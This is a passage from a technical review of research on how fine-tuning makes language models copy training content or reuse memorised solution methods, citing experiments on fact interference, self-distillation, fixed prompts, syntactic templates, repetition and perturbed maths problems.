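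Measuring the similarities directly would be a stronger test, but $K$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and a longer answer needs many such matrices. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses only the first token of each answer and an approximation that needs less memory.

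### New facts that damage old ones

Research on factual errors provides better evidence that similarity matters. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and that learning these facts makes them more likely to state falsehoods. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of this effect.

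Researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, such as questions about the capitals of places. The model's accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand reached 93% early in training but fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers trained it only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with smaller drops in accuracy.

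Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might learn to answer every question, even when it lacks the relevant facts. It might run out of capacity to store facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names that combined pieces of real ones, like "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million places with combined names, its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, even with a million new facts.

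A shortage of room should have caused losses in both cases, and so should a habit of answering regardless. The difference therefore favours interference. Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of the invented names with tokens from identifiers. They measured how similar each kind was to real cities inside the base model, then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

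| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Made from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Because the similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, training could not have produced this order.

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the model's internal representations of real places that were not in the training set. In the first pass through the data, these representations shifted by about 5% on a scale based on the angle between the old and new versions. The shift stayed near 5% when the model learned facts about identifiers, but reached about 11% when it learned facts about name-like places.

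### Why overlap would cause errors

Kaplan and colleagues propose an explanation much like the two-answer example. They treat the model as a memory that links a representation of each place, its key, to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" strengthens the link between Bergadena's key and "Greece". Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's, so "Greece" also becomes more likely for Milan. If this increase is larger than the lead "Italy" had over "Greece", the model answers that Milan is in Greece.

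They estimate the chance of losing a fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer, $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and $S$ is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The function $g$ decreases, so facts with a large lead are safer.

The model lost more accuracy on facts it had known less reliably. In the main experiment, accuracy on facts it had answered correctly under some prompts but not others fell by 21 points, from 64% to 43%, compared with 13 points for well-known facts. The losses also levelled off once the model had learned the new facts, as expected if the size of each update depends on the remaining error.

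The weakest facts, which the model had never given as its first answer in the preliminary tests, are an exception. Accuracy on them was about 4% to 5% after training on known facts alone, compared with 14% when the training set also included new facts. Interference from new facts cannot explain this difference, because accuracy was lower without them.

The formula also fails if the measured similarities go into it directly. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give a value of $S$ of at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, $S$ cannot exceed 10,000, because no similarity is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused a larger drop than the names, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Kaplan and colleagues describe their model as qualitative. One likely reason for the mismatch is that representations inside language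 models often share a large common component, so even unrelated words can have a fairly high similarity. A score of 0.45 may then reflect very little of the overlap that causes errors.

The experiment also does not identify which feature of the names matters. "Bergadena" is spelled like real place names, but the model also represents it as more city-like than an identifier. The model can also easily tell the identifiers from real places by their "Loc_" prefix.

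For template overfitting, the larger gap is that the main results count lost facts but do not show whether a wrong answer came from a similar training example. If the model placed Bergamo in Greece after learning that the invented place Bergadena is there, that would be much closer to template overfitting than choosing a country at random. Comparing each wrong country with the countries of the most similar invented places would show whether the errors came from those examples.

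The task also differs, because the model had to recall each fact from memory, whereas the firm's model is given the company's details in its prompt. Interference may be less harmful when the prompt contains the right answer, although Li and Liu's models replaced a growth rate even when the passage stated it.

### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier version of itself. They first trained for one pass on known facts, so that the model learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then trained on all the facts with a combined loss:

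$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss. The second is zero when the model gives the same probabilities as the teacher on the training examples, and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.

With self-distillation, accuracy on known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, to 91%, compared with a drop of about 15 points in ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned 93% of the new facts, slightly less than the 95% it learned with ordinary fine-tuning. In the experiment with name-like places, self-distillation also kept the movement of internal representations near 5%, about the same as with identifiers.

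Methods that restrict the weights were less effective than self-distillation. Accuracy on known facts was 80% to 83% with LoRA, with a penalty for moving away from earlier weights, and with two other methods, even at the best settings tested. Kaplan and colleagues say self-distillation works better because it limits changes in the outputs, where the interference occurs, while weight penalties restrict harmful and harmless changes alike.

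Training only the attention layers preserved 93% accuracy on known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This method may suit a developer who wants to teach a format but no new information.

Self-distillation also helped on more ordinary data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, and self-distillation reduced that drop to 1.7 points. An automatic judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often than the ordinary fine-tuned model's.

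To apply the method to template overfitting, researchers would need to choose the teacher carefully. A teacher that has already learned the template would help preserve it, and Li and Liu's models had learned theirs after one pass through the data. The base model, before any fine-tuning, would avoid this problem, but in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, using it as the teacher slowed the learning of new facts and gave the lowest accuracy on known ones, possibly because it had not yet learned the question format.

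### Coffee mugs and tea cups

An experiment with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion comes closer to showing a template spread to a similar prompt. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) noticed that the model sometimes placed a tank top in a scene associated with T-shirts. However, online shops reuse the same scenes for different products, so the training data might have contained that combination.

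To rule this out, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of coffee mugs that used a few fixed scenes with changing designs, then asked it for tea cups. The backgrounds blended the mug scenes or echoed their colours and textures, even though the fine-tuning data contained no tea cups. The model showed the cups from above, an angle that none of the mug pictures used, so the cups were not copies.

Yarkoni and colleagues also generated T-shirts, as an example of a dissimilar product, but report no result for them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a template can spread to a related prompt, but it doesn't show whether less similar products were less affected.

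### Which kind of similarity matters

In the formula, similarity means that two predictions depend on the weights in the same way. Prompts can be similar in this sense because they share a subject, a format or particular words. The experiments do not yet show which of these matters most.

Ren and Sutherland compared rewordings of the training answers that kept the meaning with versions that kept the format but changed the meaning. During fine-tuning, the models usually gave higher probabilities to the versions that kept the format, so the researchers suggested that the models might be more sensitive to format than to meaning.

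That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the same-format versions might have been more likely from the start. Another of their comparisons suggests the opposite. They tracked the same kinds of rewording for prompts outside the training set, where the model had not learned the original answer. The difference between training and unseen prompts was greater for rewordings that kept the meaning. Both comparisons also concern similar answers to the same prompt, rather than answers to similar prompts.

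Ordinary measures of text similarity may miss the resemblance that lets a training example change the answer to another prompt. Ghosh and colleagues used one such measure to compare test prompts with the training examples that their experts had named as the sources of mistakes, and the average score was only 0.418. Either the model treated the texts as more alike than the score indicates, or the experts misidentified some of the sources.

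Resemblance may not be the only cause. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when models hallucinate, their answers mimic those paired with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. On this view, an unfamiliar prompt elicits the kind of answer the model was trained to give to unfamiliar examples, even if the subject is different. This could explain why Li and Liu's models supplied stock amounts for passages that contained none, but it less naturally explains the replacement of a growth rate that was in the passage. Researchers could separate the two causes by testing passages that all lack the amount but resemble the training examples to different degrees. If resemblance matters, the stock amounts should become rarer as the passages become less similar.

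## Which data and training choices make it more likely?

Fine-tuning sets for a single task always contain similar prompts, but developers can choose how much the prompts and answers vary, how often the model sees each one and how far training moves the weights. Few experiments change one of these choices and then count copied content. Most measure something related, such as accuracy on altered prompts or the model's ability to reproduce training text.

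### Instructions that never change

The best controlled evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, whose card-playing models kept counting a jack as 10 after the prompt changed its value to 5. In a second experiment, they trained a Qwen and a Llama model on 3,981 positions from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. Each position was paired with the right next move, and every training prompt called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts used the same kind of puzzle but renamed the moves, for instance as the numbers 1 to 4.

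For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained both models again with varied prompts. Each of these prompts replaced the four names with random words and explained what they meant. The table gives the share of puzzles solved:

| Training prompts | Model | Usual names | New names (three sets) | New names, scored by the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Qwen | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Fixed | Llama | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
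| Varied | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0 |
| Varied | Llama | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0 |

The last column reports results for the Sokoban counterpart of the fake card game. The models trained on fixed prompts did well on that test, so they could still solve the puzzles and were ignoring the new names.

A model has to read the position of the boxes to lower its loss, because the position changes from one example to the next. If the names of the moves never change, reading them never lowers the loss, so training doesn't teach the model to read them. Lin and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method, which raises the scores a little but could hardly produce a gap between 0 and about 0.9. The larger limitation is that they tested only two games and two base models.

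Varied prompts also helped in the card game. When face cards counted as 5, Qwen's success rate rose from 0.23 to 0.71 and Llama's from 0 to 0.64. When they counted as 12, both models stayed at 0.10 or below. Unfamiliar numbers probably explain that failure better than ignored instructions do, because the models did equally badly on problems that included numbers from 14 to 19.

The form of the answers also mattered. Models trained on worked solutions instead of bare answers scored about 0.9 when face cards counted as 5, even though their training prompts never varied. Worked solutions helped less in Sokoban, where scores on renamed moves ranged from 0.21 to 0.80. This comparison does not isolate the effect of form, because another model wrote the worked solutions.

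### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A training set can also have regularities that its developers never notice. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the link between topics and grammatical patterns, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If all the geography questions in a training set share one pattern, a model may use it to determine what kind of answer to give.

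The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact had its own pattern, with deliberately neutral wording. For example, a place might have "a fundamental association with" its country, and the model had to supply the country. The "cross-domain" tests put a fact into a pattern from another subject, such as a place into the pattern for genres.

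They also tested five versions of each prompt, which they illustrate with a question about Paris. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions:

| Version | Illustration | Accuracy with the subject's own pattern | Accuracy with another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
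| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Changing the pattern lowered the model's accuracy by 41 points, while replacing words with their opposites lowered it by only 2. Greater size did not help, as the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the pattern changed.

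However, accuracy dropped to 0.22 when random words filled the pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough. Shaib and colleagues open their paper with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question about Paris, but the models in this experiment usually failed such prompts.

The neutral wording also makes the result harder to interpret. France has a "fundamental association" with both Europe and Paris, so the pattern may have been the only clue to whether the correct answer was a continent or a capital. If so, relying on the pattern was the right thing to learn from this training set. The experiment shows that models readily learn a perfect link between pattern and subject, but the links in ordinary training data are much looser.

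Accuracy scores also don't show what the models wrote when they were wrong. If a model completed a statement about a place with "jazz" because the sentence had the pattern used for genres, that would be template overfitting, whereas completing it with a random wrong country would not.

### The same test on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then tested models that other developers had trained. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data with a fixed set of wordings for each task. One task was to label a text as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in the prompt, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar wordings and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 1.00 to 0.44, and GPT-4o's from 0.69 to 0.36.

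These drops are weak evidence. The researchers did not know which wordings each model had seen with which texts, so they counted a wording as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. Any model that is sensitive to phrasing will do better on a close variant of a prompt it got right than on a variant of one it got wrong, regardless of its training data.

OLMo's other scores also fit the explanation poorly. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on grammar should still do well when antonyms replace the key words. OLMo scored 0.46 on those prompts, which suggests it relied more on particular words. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2.

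### Patterns that predate fine-tuning

Some of the sameness in a fine-tuned model's output comes from pre-training. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for syntactic templates, their term for part-of-speech sequences that recur across a model's outputs. They focused on OLMo-7B because its training data is public. According to their abstract, 76% of the templates in model-generated text also occur in the pre-training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text.

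The main text gives slightly different figures, 75% and 34%, and describes the second as the rate for randomly chosen sequences that are not templates. Some of the gap between the two rates would appear even if the model had copied nothing, because a sequence that is frequent in one collection of English text is likely to be frequent in another.

At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model already predicted text in these templates much better than other text, so fine-tuning cannot have introduced most of them. A repeated template in a fine-tuned model's output is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning data caused it, unless the base model doesn't produce the same template.

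Fine-tuning may still cause models to copy content. A single template covers both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", so knowing the template reveals little about the words that fill it. Li and Liu's fine-tuned models kept writing "operating cash flow of USD", which their base model never did. Pre-training on ordinary grammar does not explain that difference.

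One example from the 2024 study does resemble those financial summaries. The researchers gave OLMo the start of a pre-training text that listed industrial rents of $5.94 and $5.63 per square foot. The model reproduced the sentences almost word for word but gave both rents as $13.92. A model can evidently learn a sentence without learning the number in it, which makes it more plausible that Li and Liu's models did the same.

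Researchers disagree about how much of the wider loss of variety comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces uniform outputs back to base models. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models' stories less varied, and that putting the prompt in the model's chat format usually reduced variety further. Both stages could contribute, but the comparison with base models in *Mind the Gap* is hard to interpret because those models often failed to write a story at all, and rambling text can count as varied.

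### Seeing the same text again

Developers often make several passes, or epochs, through a fine-tuning set. Repetition usually goes together with a small set of problems, so it is hard to tell which of the two does any damage. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, separated them by training three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on correct solutions to maths problems, with the same number of updates for each:

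- The "drilled" model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The "fresh-solution" model saw the same problems equally often, but with a different solution each time.
- The "once-trained" model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.

All three models then solved about 95% of the test problems, as the base model had. Sheikh next trained them for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to maths. The drilled model fell to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. Since the fresh-solution model had been trained on the same few problems as the drilled one, the drop must have come from repeating the text of the solutions.

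A harsher second stage, with three times the learning rate, reduced the drilled model to 59.3% but did not harm a version that had seen each solution only about three times. The size of the effect is uncertain because the extra loss in this harsher stage ranged from 13 to 61 points across different sets of drilled problems.

The experiment measures how well a skill survives later training, not template overfitting. The damaged models often stopped after a few lines or repeated themselves, and there is no sign that they were copying old solutions. The drilled model had not memorised its training set either. Its first choice of token matched 90.7% of the tokens in the solutions it had trained on, only slightly more than the base model's 85.1%. The experiment does show that repeated wording can affect a model in ways that repeated problems do not, even when test scores look normal.

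Other research suggests that repetition can help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training for more epochs with training on more examples, using long worked solutions and the same amount of computation. According to Sheikh, training many times on 400 examples worked better than training once on 128 times as many. More repetition stopped helping when the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions.

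The two results mostly apply at different times. The benefits of repetition appear right after training, when Sheikh's drilled model also seemed fine, and the harm appears later. The results conflict more directly when the skill is new. Sheikh also taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a fixed length, which the base model could hardly ever do. After training, the drilled model solved 37.9% of the test problems and the once-trained model solved 66.3%.

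### Epochs and learning rate

Longer training can narrow a model's answers without lowering its accuracy. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, the model scored 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, but its perplexity on the reference solutions became about 4.5 times as high. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, so the model trained for longer gave far less probability to correct solutions written by someone else.

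Models reached this state sooner with a higher learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, perplexity took about 20 epochs to reach a similar level. Perplexity began to rise earlier in full-parameter fine-tuning than with LoRA, and it rose more when LoRA changed more of the model's matrices. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' results, in which full-parameter models borrowed far more than LoRA models.

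The narrowing had drawbacks that the GSM8K score did not measure. The ten-epoch model's answers were less varied. Adding a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" lowered its average accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the three-epoch model. On six less familiar maths tests, its average score was 2.1 points lower than the three-epoch model's.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that such a model tends to follow a line of reasoning from its training data. Their measurements are consistent with this idea but do not test it, because a high perplexity shows only that the model assigns low probability to the reference solution. That could happen whether the model is copying a training example or has developed its own style.

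Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, measured copying more directly. They fine-tuned eight models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. They counted a text as memorised if a model prompted with 12 to 20 tokens of it produced the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best score on held-out data. A model may therefore reproduce part of its training set even if the developer stops training at the best score.

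Continuing a memorized text from its opening is easier for a model than inserting that text into an answer to a new question, so these counts do not measure how often template overfitting occurs. It can occur after a single epoch, as it did in Li and Liu's models.

### The type of task

An older comparison suggests that some tasks encourage memorisation more than others. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned T5-base (220 million parameters) on five tasks. They then gave it the first 50 tokens of training inputs (fewer for translation) and used plagiarism-detection software to check whether its output copied or paraphrased any of the rest.

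| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% |

The tasks used different datasets, so the researchers ran a control experiment on a single collection of clothing reviews. A model trained to summarise the reviews memorised more than a model trained to label them as positive or negative. The number of epochs mattered only for some tasks. The memorisation rate for medical dialogue rose from 1.60% after one epoch to 8.27% after ten, while the rate for sentiment hardly changed.

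Zeng and colleagues think that summarising makes a model memorise more because it must use most of the input, whereas a few words may reveal the sentiment of a review. They found that the models' attention spread widely over the input in summarisation and dialogue, but concentrated on a few words in classification and reading comprehension. This is only a correlation, since they did not test whether changing the attention changes memorisation. Output length may be a simpler explanation, because the software counted only matches of at least 50 characters, and a model trained to answer in a word or two may write too little to produce one.

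The study also looked for leaked training inputs, whereas template overfitting involves training answers. Still, its ranking agrees with later work. Slack and Al Moubayed saw the strongest early signs of memorisation in summarisation and in following open-ended instructions, and they note that news writing is full of stock phrases. Li and Liu's models got worse at summaries but not at lists of key points. They interpret the change as a shift from condensing the source to writing a standard financial story, but they did not test this separately.

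Training on many tasks may reduce memorisation. Flan-T5, which was trained on a broad mixture of tasks including the same news summaries, had a memorisation rate of 4.96%, compared with 22.32% for the model trained on those summaries alone. But Flan-T5's rate was also well below T5-base's 13.98% before any fine-tuning. Flan-T5 may respond differently to a fragment of text with no instruction, so the comparison is weak evidence that it memorised less.

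### Model size and amount of data

Larger models tend to memorise more. When Zeng and colleagues scaled T5 from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, memorisation rose in summarisation and dialogue but stayed low in sentiment classification and question answering. Slack and Al Moubayed found stronger signs of memorisation in larger Pythia models. Ruan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that perplexity rose faster in the larger ones.

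A model that can memorise more does not necessarily misuse what it has memorised more often. In the experiment with grammatical patterns, accuracy on paraphrased prompts about the training subject rose from 0.53 in the smallest OLMo-2 model to 0.84 in the largest, but the largest model still lost about half its accuracy when the prompt used another subject's pattern. The effect of size on template overfitting remains unknown, because none of these studies measures how often models of different sizes put training content into answers where it does not belong.

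The effect of the amount of data is just as hard to isolate. Ruan and colleagues found rising perplexity with 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, but they kept the number of epochs fixed, so the larger sets also meant more updates. Li and Liu's attempt to control for the amount of data has the problems described earlier. In Sheikh's experiment, training on a few hundred problems did no harm as long as the solutions kept changing, which suggests that variety may matter more than the number of examples.

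### Machine-written answers

Many developers now train models on answers written by other models. These answers tend to be long and uniform. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that model-written responses were about three times as long as human ones and used a less varied vocabulary. Responses from larger models were no more diverse than those from smaller ones. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* cites research in which models trained on such answers inherited and amplified their lack of variety.

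Uniform answers plausibly encourage template overfitting, because training reinforces a phrase each time it appears in an answer. But the comparison of human and machine writing examined only the answers, and a model trained on them might still use its input properly. The experiments with Li and Liu's synthetic data and the AI-written Alpaca answers show that the failure can occur with machine-written data. Neither included human-written answers to the same prompts, so they can't show whether machine-written data makes the failure more likely.

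Sheikh's results suggest that training on machine-written solutions is not harmful in itself. A language model wrote every solution in the main experiment, including those for the two models that later training did not harm. The drilled model differed from the fresh-solution model only in that its training repeated the same wording.

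## Do models reuse whole solution methods too?

A model can also carry over the steps of a solution, applying a familiar method to a problem that needs a different one. This is harder to spot than an invented sum of money, because every number and name in the answer may come from the current input. Tracing it is also harder, since thousands of training solutions may use the same steps. Researchers therefore mostly test for it indirectly, by changing a problem so that the usual method fails and checking whether the model still uses it.

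### Right angles that are not there

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models check that a theorem applies before using it. The Pythagorean theorem holds only in right-angled triangles. The researchers asked models whether it applied to a triangle, varied the size of angle B, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Some questions mentioned a "right angle" even though B was not 90 degrees, and those words pushed the models towards "yes". The models tended to favour the theorem even when it did not apply.

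This test may be flawed. A triangle in which B measures 80 degrees can have its right angle at another corner. Unless the question rules that out, the phrase "right angle" is some justification for answering "yes".

A second test avoids the ambiguity. It describes a circle with centre O, a diameter AC, another point B on the circle, and a line AP tangent to the circle at A. Of the angles in the test, only OAP and ABC are right angles, but the models also assigned 90 degrees to other angles, such as BAP and BCO. They had apparently linked the word "tangent" with right angles without working out which lines were perpendicular.

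Base models already made this second mistake, and ordinary fine-tuning on problems and solutions made it more common. Only the increase could count as template overfitting, but Peng and colleagues did not match the wrong answers to particular training solutions.

### Training on theorems instead of solutions

Peng and colleagues attribute this to training on solved problems, which show theorems in use but rarely show when they do not apply. A model can then lower its loss by linking words in the problem to steps in the solution. They instead trained models on descriptions of theorems. Each description states the theorem's conditions and what its symbols refer to, then gives worked examples and a counterexample in which a condition fails. Other training texts show how to combine several theorems.

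The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM1K, a test of basic arithmetic:

| Model | Test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Theorem training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM1K | 56.3 | 39.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM1K | 73.9 | 64.2 | 76.1 |
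| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM1K | 39.9 | 26.7 | 41.4 |

These small models score far below larger ones. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) reports a top score of 96.4%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the maximum.

Theorem training clearly worked better than ordinary fine-tuning here, but the reason is uncertain. Peng and colleagues say the two methods use the same knowledge, since they took the theorems from the same training problems. But their published prompts show that a language model listed the names of the theorems in each solution, then explained each theorem from its name alone. The definitions, examples and counterexamples were therefore new material. The two training sets differed in author, style and content, as well as in whether they stated conditions.

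The arithmetic scores are also evidence against the idea that misapplied theorems caused the damage. Basic arithmetic needs few theorems, yet ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 17 points on GSM1K and only 7 on MATH-500. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to write shorter solutions. In three of the four sample problems that Peng and colleagues print, the ordinarily fine-tuned model's working is much shorter than the base model's.

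The theorem texts are not always correct. In one printed sample, point D lies on side BC of a triangle and BD bisects the angle at B, which is impossible because BD runs along the side. If many of the texts have such errors, the gains may come more from their careful, step-by-step style than from the conditions they state.

A correct final answer does not prove that a model applied its theorems properly, either. In another sample, the theorem-trained model had to solve $(x-3)^3 + (x-7)^3 = (2x-10)^3$. It expanded the right-hand side with $400x$ instead of $600x$, then produced a factorisation that does not follow from its own equation. It still gave the correct roots, 3, 5 and 7.

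A fairer comparison would have the same language model write detailed solutions to the training problems, at about the same total length as the theorem texts. Removing only the conditions and counterexamples from the theorem texts would then show how much those parts matter.

### Small edits that defeat the usual method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, built a larger test using problems that look familiar. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, the competition problem set behind MATH-500, and had 12 PhD students write two variants of each. The simple variant changes details such as numbers, so the original method still works. The hard variant makes a similarly small edit, but one that stops the original method from working. Both variants have different answers from the original, so repeating a memorised answer never helps.

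In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now have the middle seat, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

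All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard variants. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the simple variants and 78.5% of the hard ones. The drop does not directly measure reuse of methods, because most hard variants also require more advanced mathematics. *RIDE (2025)* reports an average relative drop of 21.7% on rewritten competition problems, but it has the same limitation because its rewriting method is designed to make problems harder.

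To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues compared 20 wrong answers with solutions to the easier versions. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to methods or assumptions carried over from the original problem. The estimates are rough, but the individual cases are persuasive. For example, one original problem asked for all the integers that satisfied an equation, and the variant asked for only the smallest. o1-mini listed all of them in 5 of 20 attempts at the variant.

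The results do not show where the models learned these methods. If fine-tuning on the MATH training set were the cause, models should do worse on hard variants of training problems than on hard variants of test problems. There was no consistent difference between the two. This is only weak evidence against fine-tuning as a cause, because training and test problems share methods and the developers of most of these models do not publish their training data.

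MetaMath-13B is an exception. Its developers fine-tuned it on rewritten problems from MATH's training half, among other data. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from that half but only 7.3% of their simple variants, which need the same method. It had probably learned the solutions to particular problems but not a method it could use on new numbers.

### Later models on the same problems

Models have improved a great deal on this test. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, ran six open models on the 115 problems from MATH's test set. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 84.0% of the hard variants, compared with 77.4% for o1-mini and 41.7% for GPT-4o on the same variants in 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 solve far harder mathematics, so the early scores are mainly of historical interest.

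Song and colleagues also examined how the models solved the problems. A language model labelled each step with one or more of 11 kinds of action, such as splitting a problem into cases or working backwards from the goal. The researchers then measured how far the mix of actions shifted between the original problem and each variant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for five of the models:

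| Model | Original solved (%) | Simple solved (%) | Hard solved (%) | Shift, simple | Shift, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0 | 95.0 | 71.0 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 97.0 | 94.0 | 76.0 | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7 | 58.3 | 31.3 | 0.152 | 0.253 |

In all six models, the mix of actions shifted more on the hard variants than on the simple ones, and the difference was already present in the first five steps. If the models had replayed the original solution, the mix should have shifted no more on the hard variants. A lower score on the hard variants is therefore not enough to show that a model reused the old method.

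However, the categories are too broad to rule out reuse. A model could split a problem into more cases and still apply the wrong formula in each. Harder problems may also prompt more checking and exploration regardless of the method a model uses. Song and colleagues accept that models may reuse particular techniques inappropriately.

Scores on the originals may also be inflated for some models. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the ends of the questions removed. The model's average score fell from 68.5% to 31.0% as the questions got shorter, which is still high for problems it could not fully read. If a model has seen the originals before, that exposure explains part of the gap between its scores on the originals and the variants.

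Models also fall back on familiar answers outside competition mathematics. *MatheMagic (2025)* changes the rules of arithmetic in the prompt, and some models returned to standard arithmetic more often than chance would explain. *MedEinst (2026)* tests diagnosis when subtle evidence counts against the obvious answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the obvious answer at a rate of 60.9%, higher than some less capable models. Standard arithmetic and common diagnoses appear throughout pre-training data, so fine-tuning may have contributed little to these failures.

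### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Reinforcement learning gives a model no solutions to imitate, so it might seem immune to this kind of copying. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the 24-point card game and a navigation task with real street scenes. They began with supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

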